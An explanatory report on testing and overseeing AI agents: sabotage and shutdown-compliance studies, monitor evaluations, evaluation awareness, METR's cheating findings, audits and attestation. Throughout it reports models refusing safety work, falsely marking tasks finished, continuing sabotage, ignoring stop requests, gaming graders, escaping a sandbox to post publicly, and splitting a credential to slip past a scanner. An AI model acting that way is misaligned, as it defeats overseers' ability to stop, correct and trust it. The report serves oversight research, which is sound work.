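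A refusal damages control much less than sabotage, because the researcher can see it and get the work done some other way. In some of these refusals, the models also asked for more human oversight. But correction is one of the interventions that make a system controllable, and a company that relies on its models to help correct other models has a problem if they refuse. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, when working alone, also often marked a task as finished without attempting it. A researcher who looked only at the completion signal would have thought the work was done. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes reconsidered and did the task.

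Souly and colleagues measured in two ways whether the models could tell the test from real use. They first counted how often a model mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the team could not read its chain of thought, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test.

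They also asked the three Claude models directly to tell simulated sessions from AISI staff's real sessions with Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely do so, and the best of them was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But they could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios, so the simulated surroundings were convincing but the high stakes of the task revealed the test. In their international report on the evidence about AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model that passes a test may not behave the same way in real use.

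The team also cautioned that a model might sabotage research only when confident it won't be caught, that the scenarios cover a small part of safety research, and that they did not test other ways a model could cause harm. They called the results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, which seems right.

In April 2026 AISI repeated the exercise with 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that the models again showed no unprompted sabotage, and that the two newest, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios rules out only sabotage rates above about 1%.

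AISI added a harder test, in which the model takes over a task after another model has begun to sabotage it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued a task whose history included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These results show that a model that always behaves well in one test can behave badly in a slightly different one. They don't predict how often a model will sabotage real research, because models seldom inherit half-finished sabotage in practice.

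In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI included in the system card, the model did not sabotage safety research and rarely refused to help with it. But when AISI gave it very difficult simulated hacking exercises, it attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. After the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI did not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

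One way to judge a propensity test is to run it on models known to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic by training models to sabotage the company, but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag two harmless models. Three is a small sample, and an audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. A saboteur trained to conceal itself would presumably be harder to catch.

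### Do models stop when somebody tells them to?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond to a request to stop. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted the request partway through, and recorded what the agent did next. The recordings came from two standard collections of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real developers' sessions. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials.

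Some requests were blunt, such as "Stop now, please", while others gave a reason, like an emergency elsewhere in the company or a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its trusted operator. If it postponed, refused or carried on working, the researchers counted the trial as non-compliance.

Agents failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of trials. The rate was 1.4% in the SWE-chat sessions and 0.8% for the SWE-bench tasks. The averages hide large differences between models. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the test in which the agent had no means of checking the request, and another in which they placed forged stop requests in the files and data that the agent was reading. There, stopping was the mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

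| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a forged request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, an agent that obeys every stop request also obeys strangers, while one that distrusts such requests may ignore its own operator. Fable 5 ignored 23% of stop requests without the check, and none when it had the check and the accompanying instructions. Much of that 23% may have been caution, which a customer could easily mistake for defiance.

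A more general objection to studies of this kind is that models fail to stop because their instructions are ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a brief investigation of an earlier Palisade Research test in which models had resisted shutdown. Google DeepMind's researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it thought was its main goal. When they added an instruction to the prompt saying that complying with shutdown takes priority, the resistance vanished.

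An agent may be unsure who is asking it to stop, or unsure whether the request outranks the task. The signature check addresses only the first doubt. Biyani and colleagues found that some agents carried on after the check had confirmed the operator, so doubt about the sender can't explain their non-compliance. These cases made up 60.8% of non-compliant trials on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, but less than 1% of all trials in each setting.

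Uncertainty about priorities may explain part of the remaining non-compliance. The instructions listed postponing and refusing among the agent's available actions, so a model could reasonably conclude that it was allowed to choose them. In SWE-chat, 70.5% of the non-compliant responses chose one of these two actions, and some selected "postpone" even after agreeing to stop. In the other two collections, most non-compliant agents issued the next command of the task, which is harder to excuse. When ordered to stop because of the budget, Kimi K3 wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

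The objection is strong against taking these results as proof that models want to survive. It is much weaker as a defence of a company's claim of control, because people who need to stop an agent in an emergency will not always word the request carefully. An easy remedy may be for the company to tell the agent in advance that stop requests outrank the task, give it a way to verify them, and then test it with exactly those instructions.

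Even the best results are far too weak to establish the coding agent's claimed rate of one failure in 10,000 attempts. Four of the models stopped in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat trials, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.1%, or one in 1,000, on their failure rate. The true bound is higher because the trials reuse the same 50 sessions and are not independent. The study also measured only whether the model agreed to stop, not whether systems outside the model could have stopped it anyway. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would have scored perfectly if it had manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

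### Assuming the worst about the model

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. Control evaluations are therefore useful, because they don't require anyone to find out what the model is inclined to do.

A control evaluation tests an agent's safeguards, which may include limits on its permissions, a monitor that reads its actions and reasoning, and people who respond to alarms. The evaluator instructs a model to attempt something harmful while it does ordinary work, and counts how often the safeguards block or flag the attempt. The evaluator also runs many harmless tasks to measure false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every attack but be useless.

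If the safeguards pass a control evaluation, the company can say roughly how often they would catch this model, or one no better at evading them, attempting the kind of harm tested. That conclusion holds even if the model's good behaviour in other tests was an act. It may not hold for a more capable model, for kinds of harm the evaluator did not try, or if the tested model put in less than its full effort.

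OpenAI ran such tests on Astra in a replica of some of its own systems. A specialised monitor caught almost every harmful task when it could see everything the model wrote and did. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which ranks problems by urgency, did less well. It sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top rank, the one that alerts the security team immediately.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports both kinds of result. Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but better at evading the monitors when testers tell it to try. This makes it easier for OpenAI to claim that its model rarely misbehaves, but harder to claim that it would catch the model if it did. OpenAI describes the model's alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Its case for releasing Astra therefore depends more on the propensity tests, in which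 a model that recognises the test could look better than it is.

### What a monitor's alarms are worth

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. How well this works depends heavily on how rare the harmful behaviour is.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces

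- 10 × 0.8 = 8 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms
- 10 − 8 = 2 harmful actions that it misses

Only about one alarm in 126 is real, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless actions. The company can truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure, but a customer can't learn from it whether anyone will act on the eight true alarms.

People have to read all 1,008 alarms. At ten minutes each, that takes 168 hours a day, or about 30 full-time employees to cover nights and weekends. If the company employs only five, either most alarms go unread or each gets less than two minutes. Reviewers also make mistakes, and someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real. If reviewers recognise 90% of the true alarms, they identify about seven of the ten harmful actions each day.

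Response time matters just as much. An agent can delete a file in a second, so a person who reads the alarm an hour later can investigate the deletion but not prevent it. A stop as fast as OpenAI's Control Room doesn't help until a person or an automated system triggers it. The company could instead have the monitor pause every flagged action until a person has reviewed it. That would delay only about one action in a thousand, and if the reviewer was slow, the customer would lose time instead of data. The two actions the monitor missed would still go ahead.

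A company that relies on a monitor for control should report the monitor's catch rate, how many reviewers are on duty, how quickly they respond, and whether the agent waits for their response. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, reviewers recognise 90% of those, and they act in time in half of the cases they recognise. The company prevents 36% of harmful actions (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). Hiring reviewers for a night shift might raise that figure more than a better monitor.

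Real monitors may produce far fewer alarms than this one. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level. A review team can manage about seven moderate alerts a day, but the count alone doesn't show whether serious misbehaviour is rare or the monitor misses a lot of it. The monitor also reviewed actions after they had happened, so it could not prevent them.

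The 80% catch rate is the hardest number in the example to obtain. The company sees the eight harmful actions that the monitor catches, but it doesn't know that there were ten. To find one of the two misses by reading unflagged actions at random, its staff would have to read about 333,000 on average. Developers therefore estimate the catch rate from invented examples of harmful behaviour, and the estimate depends on who invents them and how. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. With ten harmful actions a day, those rates would mean anything from one miss every 50 days to more than two a day.

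## Do test results hold for the system in use?

A monitor's catch rate comes from a test, and so does nearly everything else a developer can report about a model before release. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that all such results assume that an AI's behaviour in testing is informative about its impact after deployment. This assumption fails if the model detects the test and acts differently, if a problem takes longer to appear than the test lasts, or if the company deploys a different system from the one it tested.

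### Measuring whether a model notices the test

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, is to read its chain of thought and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's reasoning suggested it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's did so in 27.7% at very high effort. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo thought this was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness and Apollo had only three days to test it.

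A model can also notice that it is being tested without mentioning it in its text. Anthropic therefore looks at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and uses a second network to translate them into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. Mythos 5.1 behaved well, and nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the translated activations described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". Such translations can be wrong, but they pick up suspicions that the model doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that in one set of tests, awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone who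 read only the text would have missed about 85% of these cases.

The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness of being tested in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 requires activations that connect the model's suspicion to something it chose to do, so noticing the test apparently affected its conduct in 43% of transcripts. According to the post, Anthropic doesn't report whether the conduct got better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious omission, because without the direction readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better than it is.

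Researchers can also show a model a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and ask it to sort them, as AISI did in its simulated lab. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from LASR Labs, found two biases in earlier measurements of this kind. The choice of model that generated the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results, enough to change which model ranked as most aware of being tested. Also, a question that one model answered well could leave another close to guessing. The benchmark corrects for both biases, but older rankings of which company's models are most aware may be unreliable.

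### Does noticing change what the model does?

The most direct experiment changes only what the model believes about the task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds up, a tester whose environment looked like a benchmark would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate about fivefold.

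Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn had reported an effect in the same direction a year earlier. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), he reported that removing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, while injecting it reduced such behaviour.

But some models behave worse when they notice they are being tested. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts a Google DeepMind study in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation and cause real damage by acting carelessly. During a hacking exercise at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's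 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models noticed the evaluation. The score alone can't settle this, because a pass is about equally likely under either explanation.

OpenAI faces a similar dispute over a test in which it gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable server nearby as bait. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in at least half of these runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Astra's system card partly answers the objection by reporting that Astra mostly wondered whether the task was impossible by design, not whether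 the server was bait. Still, a model that suspects a set-up may be careful about everything. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

The more often a model recognises tests, the more their results can understate its misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real opportunities but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the tester measures 5%, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognises 98% of them, the tester measures 0.2% and may well approve the model. Tests with a 50% recognition rate would still reveal the problem if recognition were spread evenly across them, but it probably isn't. The models AISI tested barely recognised simulated coding work but reliably spotted the sabotage scenarios, so results are likely to be least trustworthy for the behaviour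 with the highest stakes.

### What developers do about it

One remedy is to make the test more like real work, as OpenAI tried to do by replaying its employees' Codex tasks. When a judge model saw a replay beside the original and had to pick the real one, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, a good result given that 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI still found test awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's replays, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. On tasks where neither model voiced a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement, but the model might have been aware of the test without saying so.

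Anthropic also tries to make awareness of being tested harmless by asking Claude, in its published constitution, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks somebody is watching. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much more awareness than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects". The Fable 5.2 experiment is some evidence that a later model falls short of that consistency.

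Sometimes the developer abandons the test. Anthropic said it withheld full results on scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised all three too often for the company to trust the results (quoted in Willison, 2025). Withholding the results is better than publishing a misleading pass, but it leaves outsiders with no figures for the worst cases.

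None of this has stopped models' awareness of being tested from rising. Some of the best methods also require access to a model's internals, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model that works out how a test operates may also score too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research test and decrypted its answers in March 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' capabilities, encountered a worse case in June 2026.

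OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version. METR could read the raw chain of thought. It also received a guide to setting up the model in Codex and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR set out to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

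The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little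 to support it.

METR thought that OpenAI would probably detect worse misbehaviour, such as systematic power-seeking, because Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and OpenAI had caught incidents internally and shared them. But if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection. METR said that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out.

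METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Failures that take hours to appear

A model can behave differently after ten hours than after ten minutes, even if it never suspects a test. OpenAI discovered this with the long-task model whose access it had to pause, which had also disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. When this model met a barrier, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

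In a case OpenAI described in July 2026, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the submission. OpenAI soon closed it, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, which nobody could undo.

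In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the grading system. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never read it whole. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that approves actions one at a time can miss such a workaround, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

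A more persistent model can be much more likely to escape a sandbox, even if it is no cleverer and the sandbox is the same. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after five attempts escapes about 5% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts escapes 87% of the time. A test designed around the first model would badly underestimate how often the second escapes.

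Besides writing new tests, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can pause the task so the user can inspect it. The company also gave users a better view of what the model had done. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

When OpenAI replayed the earlier failures, one action the safeguards missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. OpenAI's low severity rating seems partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

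Heavy use also exposes failures. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with the checks switched off. All of this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If a behaviour occurs in one task in 10,000, a test of 4,000 ordinary tasks has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. The best a company can do is expand access slowly, watch closely and be able to stop, which is roughly the policy OpenAI adopted, though this makes the first users part of the test.

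### When the customer gets a different system

Tests are about a particular arrangement of parts, and a company or its customer can change any of them:

- the weights, the numbers that training produces, which change when the company retrains the model or compresses it to save money
- the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request
- the tools, such as a browser or a payment service
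- the permissions attached to those tools
- the monitors and filters, and whatever happens when one of them objects

Small changes to a system can have a large effect on its behaviour. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of tasks without the policy and 8.0% with it. The policy made little difference for Astra, whose rates were 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it.

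Filters can even change which model answers. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and when a filter stops Fable, an older model may answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI report, says that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks. Anthropic also audited Fable 5.1 with the filters and substitute models switched on. The complete system did slightly worse on several measures of alignment because the substitutes were less aligned, although they were less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

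UK AISI suggests retesting after significant updates, new tools, specialised training or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Outsiders can follow this advice only if they know that something has changed.

### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A customer who can't see the weights can still compare outputs. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) did this for commercial services that classify data, concentrating its samples on the kinds of input where the estimate was least certain. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted the idea to language models, whose answers vary even when nothing has changed. They treated it as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. It works like this:

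1. Collect reference answers. If the weights are public, the tester can run the model on a trusted machine. Otherwise, the tester has to save answers from the service at an agreed date.
2. Send the same prompts to the service now, many times each, with the same settings.
3. Score the similarity of pairs of answers, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Add the average similarity within the reference set to the average within the new set, and subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. If the model is the same, the result should be close to zero.
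5. Put all the answers in one pile, deal them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, check whether the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. If so, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, with the tested model answering "yes" 70% of the time and the served model 50%. Two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average similarity is 0.58 within the reference set, 0.50 within the new set and 0.50 between them, so the result is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. The tester would need about 93 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longer answers carry more information, and with an average of ten samples per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. In the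 summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released.

Compression or a watermark would also produce a difference, so a difference doesn't prove fraud or even a worse model. A company that wanted to cheat could make detection harder by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the right model, or by substituting the cheaper model in just one request in ten. In the second case, the served system in the example above would answer "yes" 68% of the time, and the tester would need about 8,400 answers from each source instead of 93. Cai and colleagues at Berkeley compared detection methods in 2025 and found that those relying on text alone struggled against subtle or randomised substitution. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word helps a great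 deal, but many services don't offer it.

Customers of closed models like GPT and Claude have no independent copy of the weights, so the test can reveal a change since the reference date but not whether the company ever served the version that evaluators saw. The test also can't detect a change that affects only one prompt in a million, or one that affects a monitor but not the model's answers.

### Asking the hardware which model ran

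Secure hardware provides stronger evidence, called attestation. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights. The customer sends a random number, the chip signs both the number and the fingerprint, and the customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public records. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old reply. If the fingerprint matches the one an evaluator published, the customer knows that the tested software is running, without seeing the weights. The machine must also tie its encryption key to the signed reply, or the company could attest one machine and send the customer's requests to another.

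Much of this already exists. Nvidia has built attestation into its AI chips since the H100 generation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, lets iPhones withhold data from a server whose software isn't in a public log, and Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Both are mainly meant to keep users' data private, but the same technology could show which model answered.

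The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. It uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the keys that Intel and AMD machines use for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running it has, so it is a bigger concern for a customer who wants to check on that company than for one who fears a distant hacker.

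Attestation would require evaluators to publish fingerprints of exactly what they tested. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, so its fingerprint would not match the released model even if OpenAI had done nothing wrong. Attestation would also have to cover the filters and any substitute models, and it can't cover tools that run elsewhere.

### What a customer can check alone

A business owns many of the systems its agents act on, and those are the easiest place for it to check whether test results hold. It can't measure evaluation awareness or inspect the weights.

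The customer can start with permissions by listing every account and credential the agent can reach, then asking the agent to do something forbidden in a harmless copy of the system. The copy should block the action even if the agent attempts it. Stray credentials need particular attention. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra once took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, and its runs were flagged more for credential searching than Sol's. When a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. The customer should therefore also check what the agent has set up.

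The customer's own logs are better evidence than the agent's account of its work. If the agent reports that it changed two files and ran the tests, the code repository and the test server should have matching records. The customer can also run a fixed set of ordinary tasks every week and record the model version each time. A sudden change in the results is a reason to ask the supplier what it changed.

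Last, the customer can test the stop function. For the coding agent with the 30-second promise, the customer can run an unannounced drill during a long task that has already reached the build server. A minute later, the logs of the customer's own machines should contain no new requests from the agent or anything it started. The engineer should then repeat the drill, this time stopping the agent by withdrawing its credentials, which doesn't depend on the supplier. Twenty drills without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, but a stop function that has never worked with the build server will probably fail the first drill.

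## What have outside reviews of AI companies established?

A customer can test the stop function and read its own logs, but it can't see how an AI company monitors its models or what AI agents do when they work on the company's internal research. Outside reviewers sometimes can. METR has published such reviews since October 2025, and they are some of the best independent evidence on whether AI companies control the systems they build.

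### Testing, reviewing and auditing

If the company that sells the coding agent hired an outsider to examine its 30-second stop, the outsider might press stop a few thousand times during realistic tasks and count the failures. The result of this test would apply to the system that was tested.

The outsider might instead read the company's safety case and look for gaps in the reasoning. A careful reader would notice that none of the trials used a build server, but would have to trust the company's claim that it ran 30,000 trials. An auditor would ask for the trial logs, rerun a sample and interview the engineers who took part in the drills. She would also want to know what the company does when a trial fails two days before a launch.

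In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. The auditor then gives assurance that the claims are accurate, or that the organisation meets a standard. They want auditors to examine whole companies, because checking one part thoroughly can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a company may guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. Similarly, a stop function may work in every product on sale but be missing from the research cluster where the company runs its strongest model.

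### Four levels of assurance

Some audits are much more thorough than others, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its normal interface, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
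| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas she didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models, and any system, process or decision she asks about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
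| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware, and sites she can inspect at short notice | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself. She reruns some of the company's tests, checks that customers get the model she examined, and compares the written policy with what staff say they do. These checks should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a company that set out to fool her, because she still assumes that the company is honest and that the areas she didn't sample resemble those she did.

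From AAL-3 upwards, auditors look for deception. One method is compute accounting, which tracks how all the company's chips were used. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its declared jobs and known idle time add up to only 2 million, the auditor can ask about the other 400,000, which might have gone to an undeclared training run. At this level, someone other than the audited company must also pay the auditor. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

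AAL-4 assumes that the company is rich, determined, and actively cheating. It is modeled on arms control, and the paper mentions verifying a future agreement between the United States and China as a possible use. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay bounties to whistleblowers who report hidden computing.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from more demand for audits, but the scale places even their own best work at the lowest level.

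### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's replies

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to METR's October 2025 review, Anthropic also argued that the conclusion would extend to future models within a specified scope.

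METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report, asked questions, and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed with the report's conclusion. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions, which probably improved the report. But this means METR was partly agreeing with an argument it had helped to improve, so its published verdict is weak evidence of how good the company's first draft was.

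The second exchange was about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's March 2026 review again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR had an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report and some other internal material. It also used public evidence, including its own measurement of the model's time horizon.

This time METR agreed, but with more serious reservations. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, the set of tests Anthropic used to look for misaligned behaviour. METR worried that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed other similar behaviour.

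METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against common, easily noticed problems, but much weaker evidence against misbehavior that occurs only in rare situations or in copies doing research inside Anthropic, where the public wouldn't see an incident. Nobody could have used this evidence to decide whether to release the model, because it came from use after the release.

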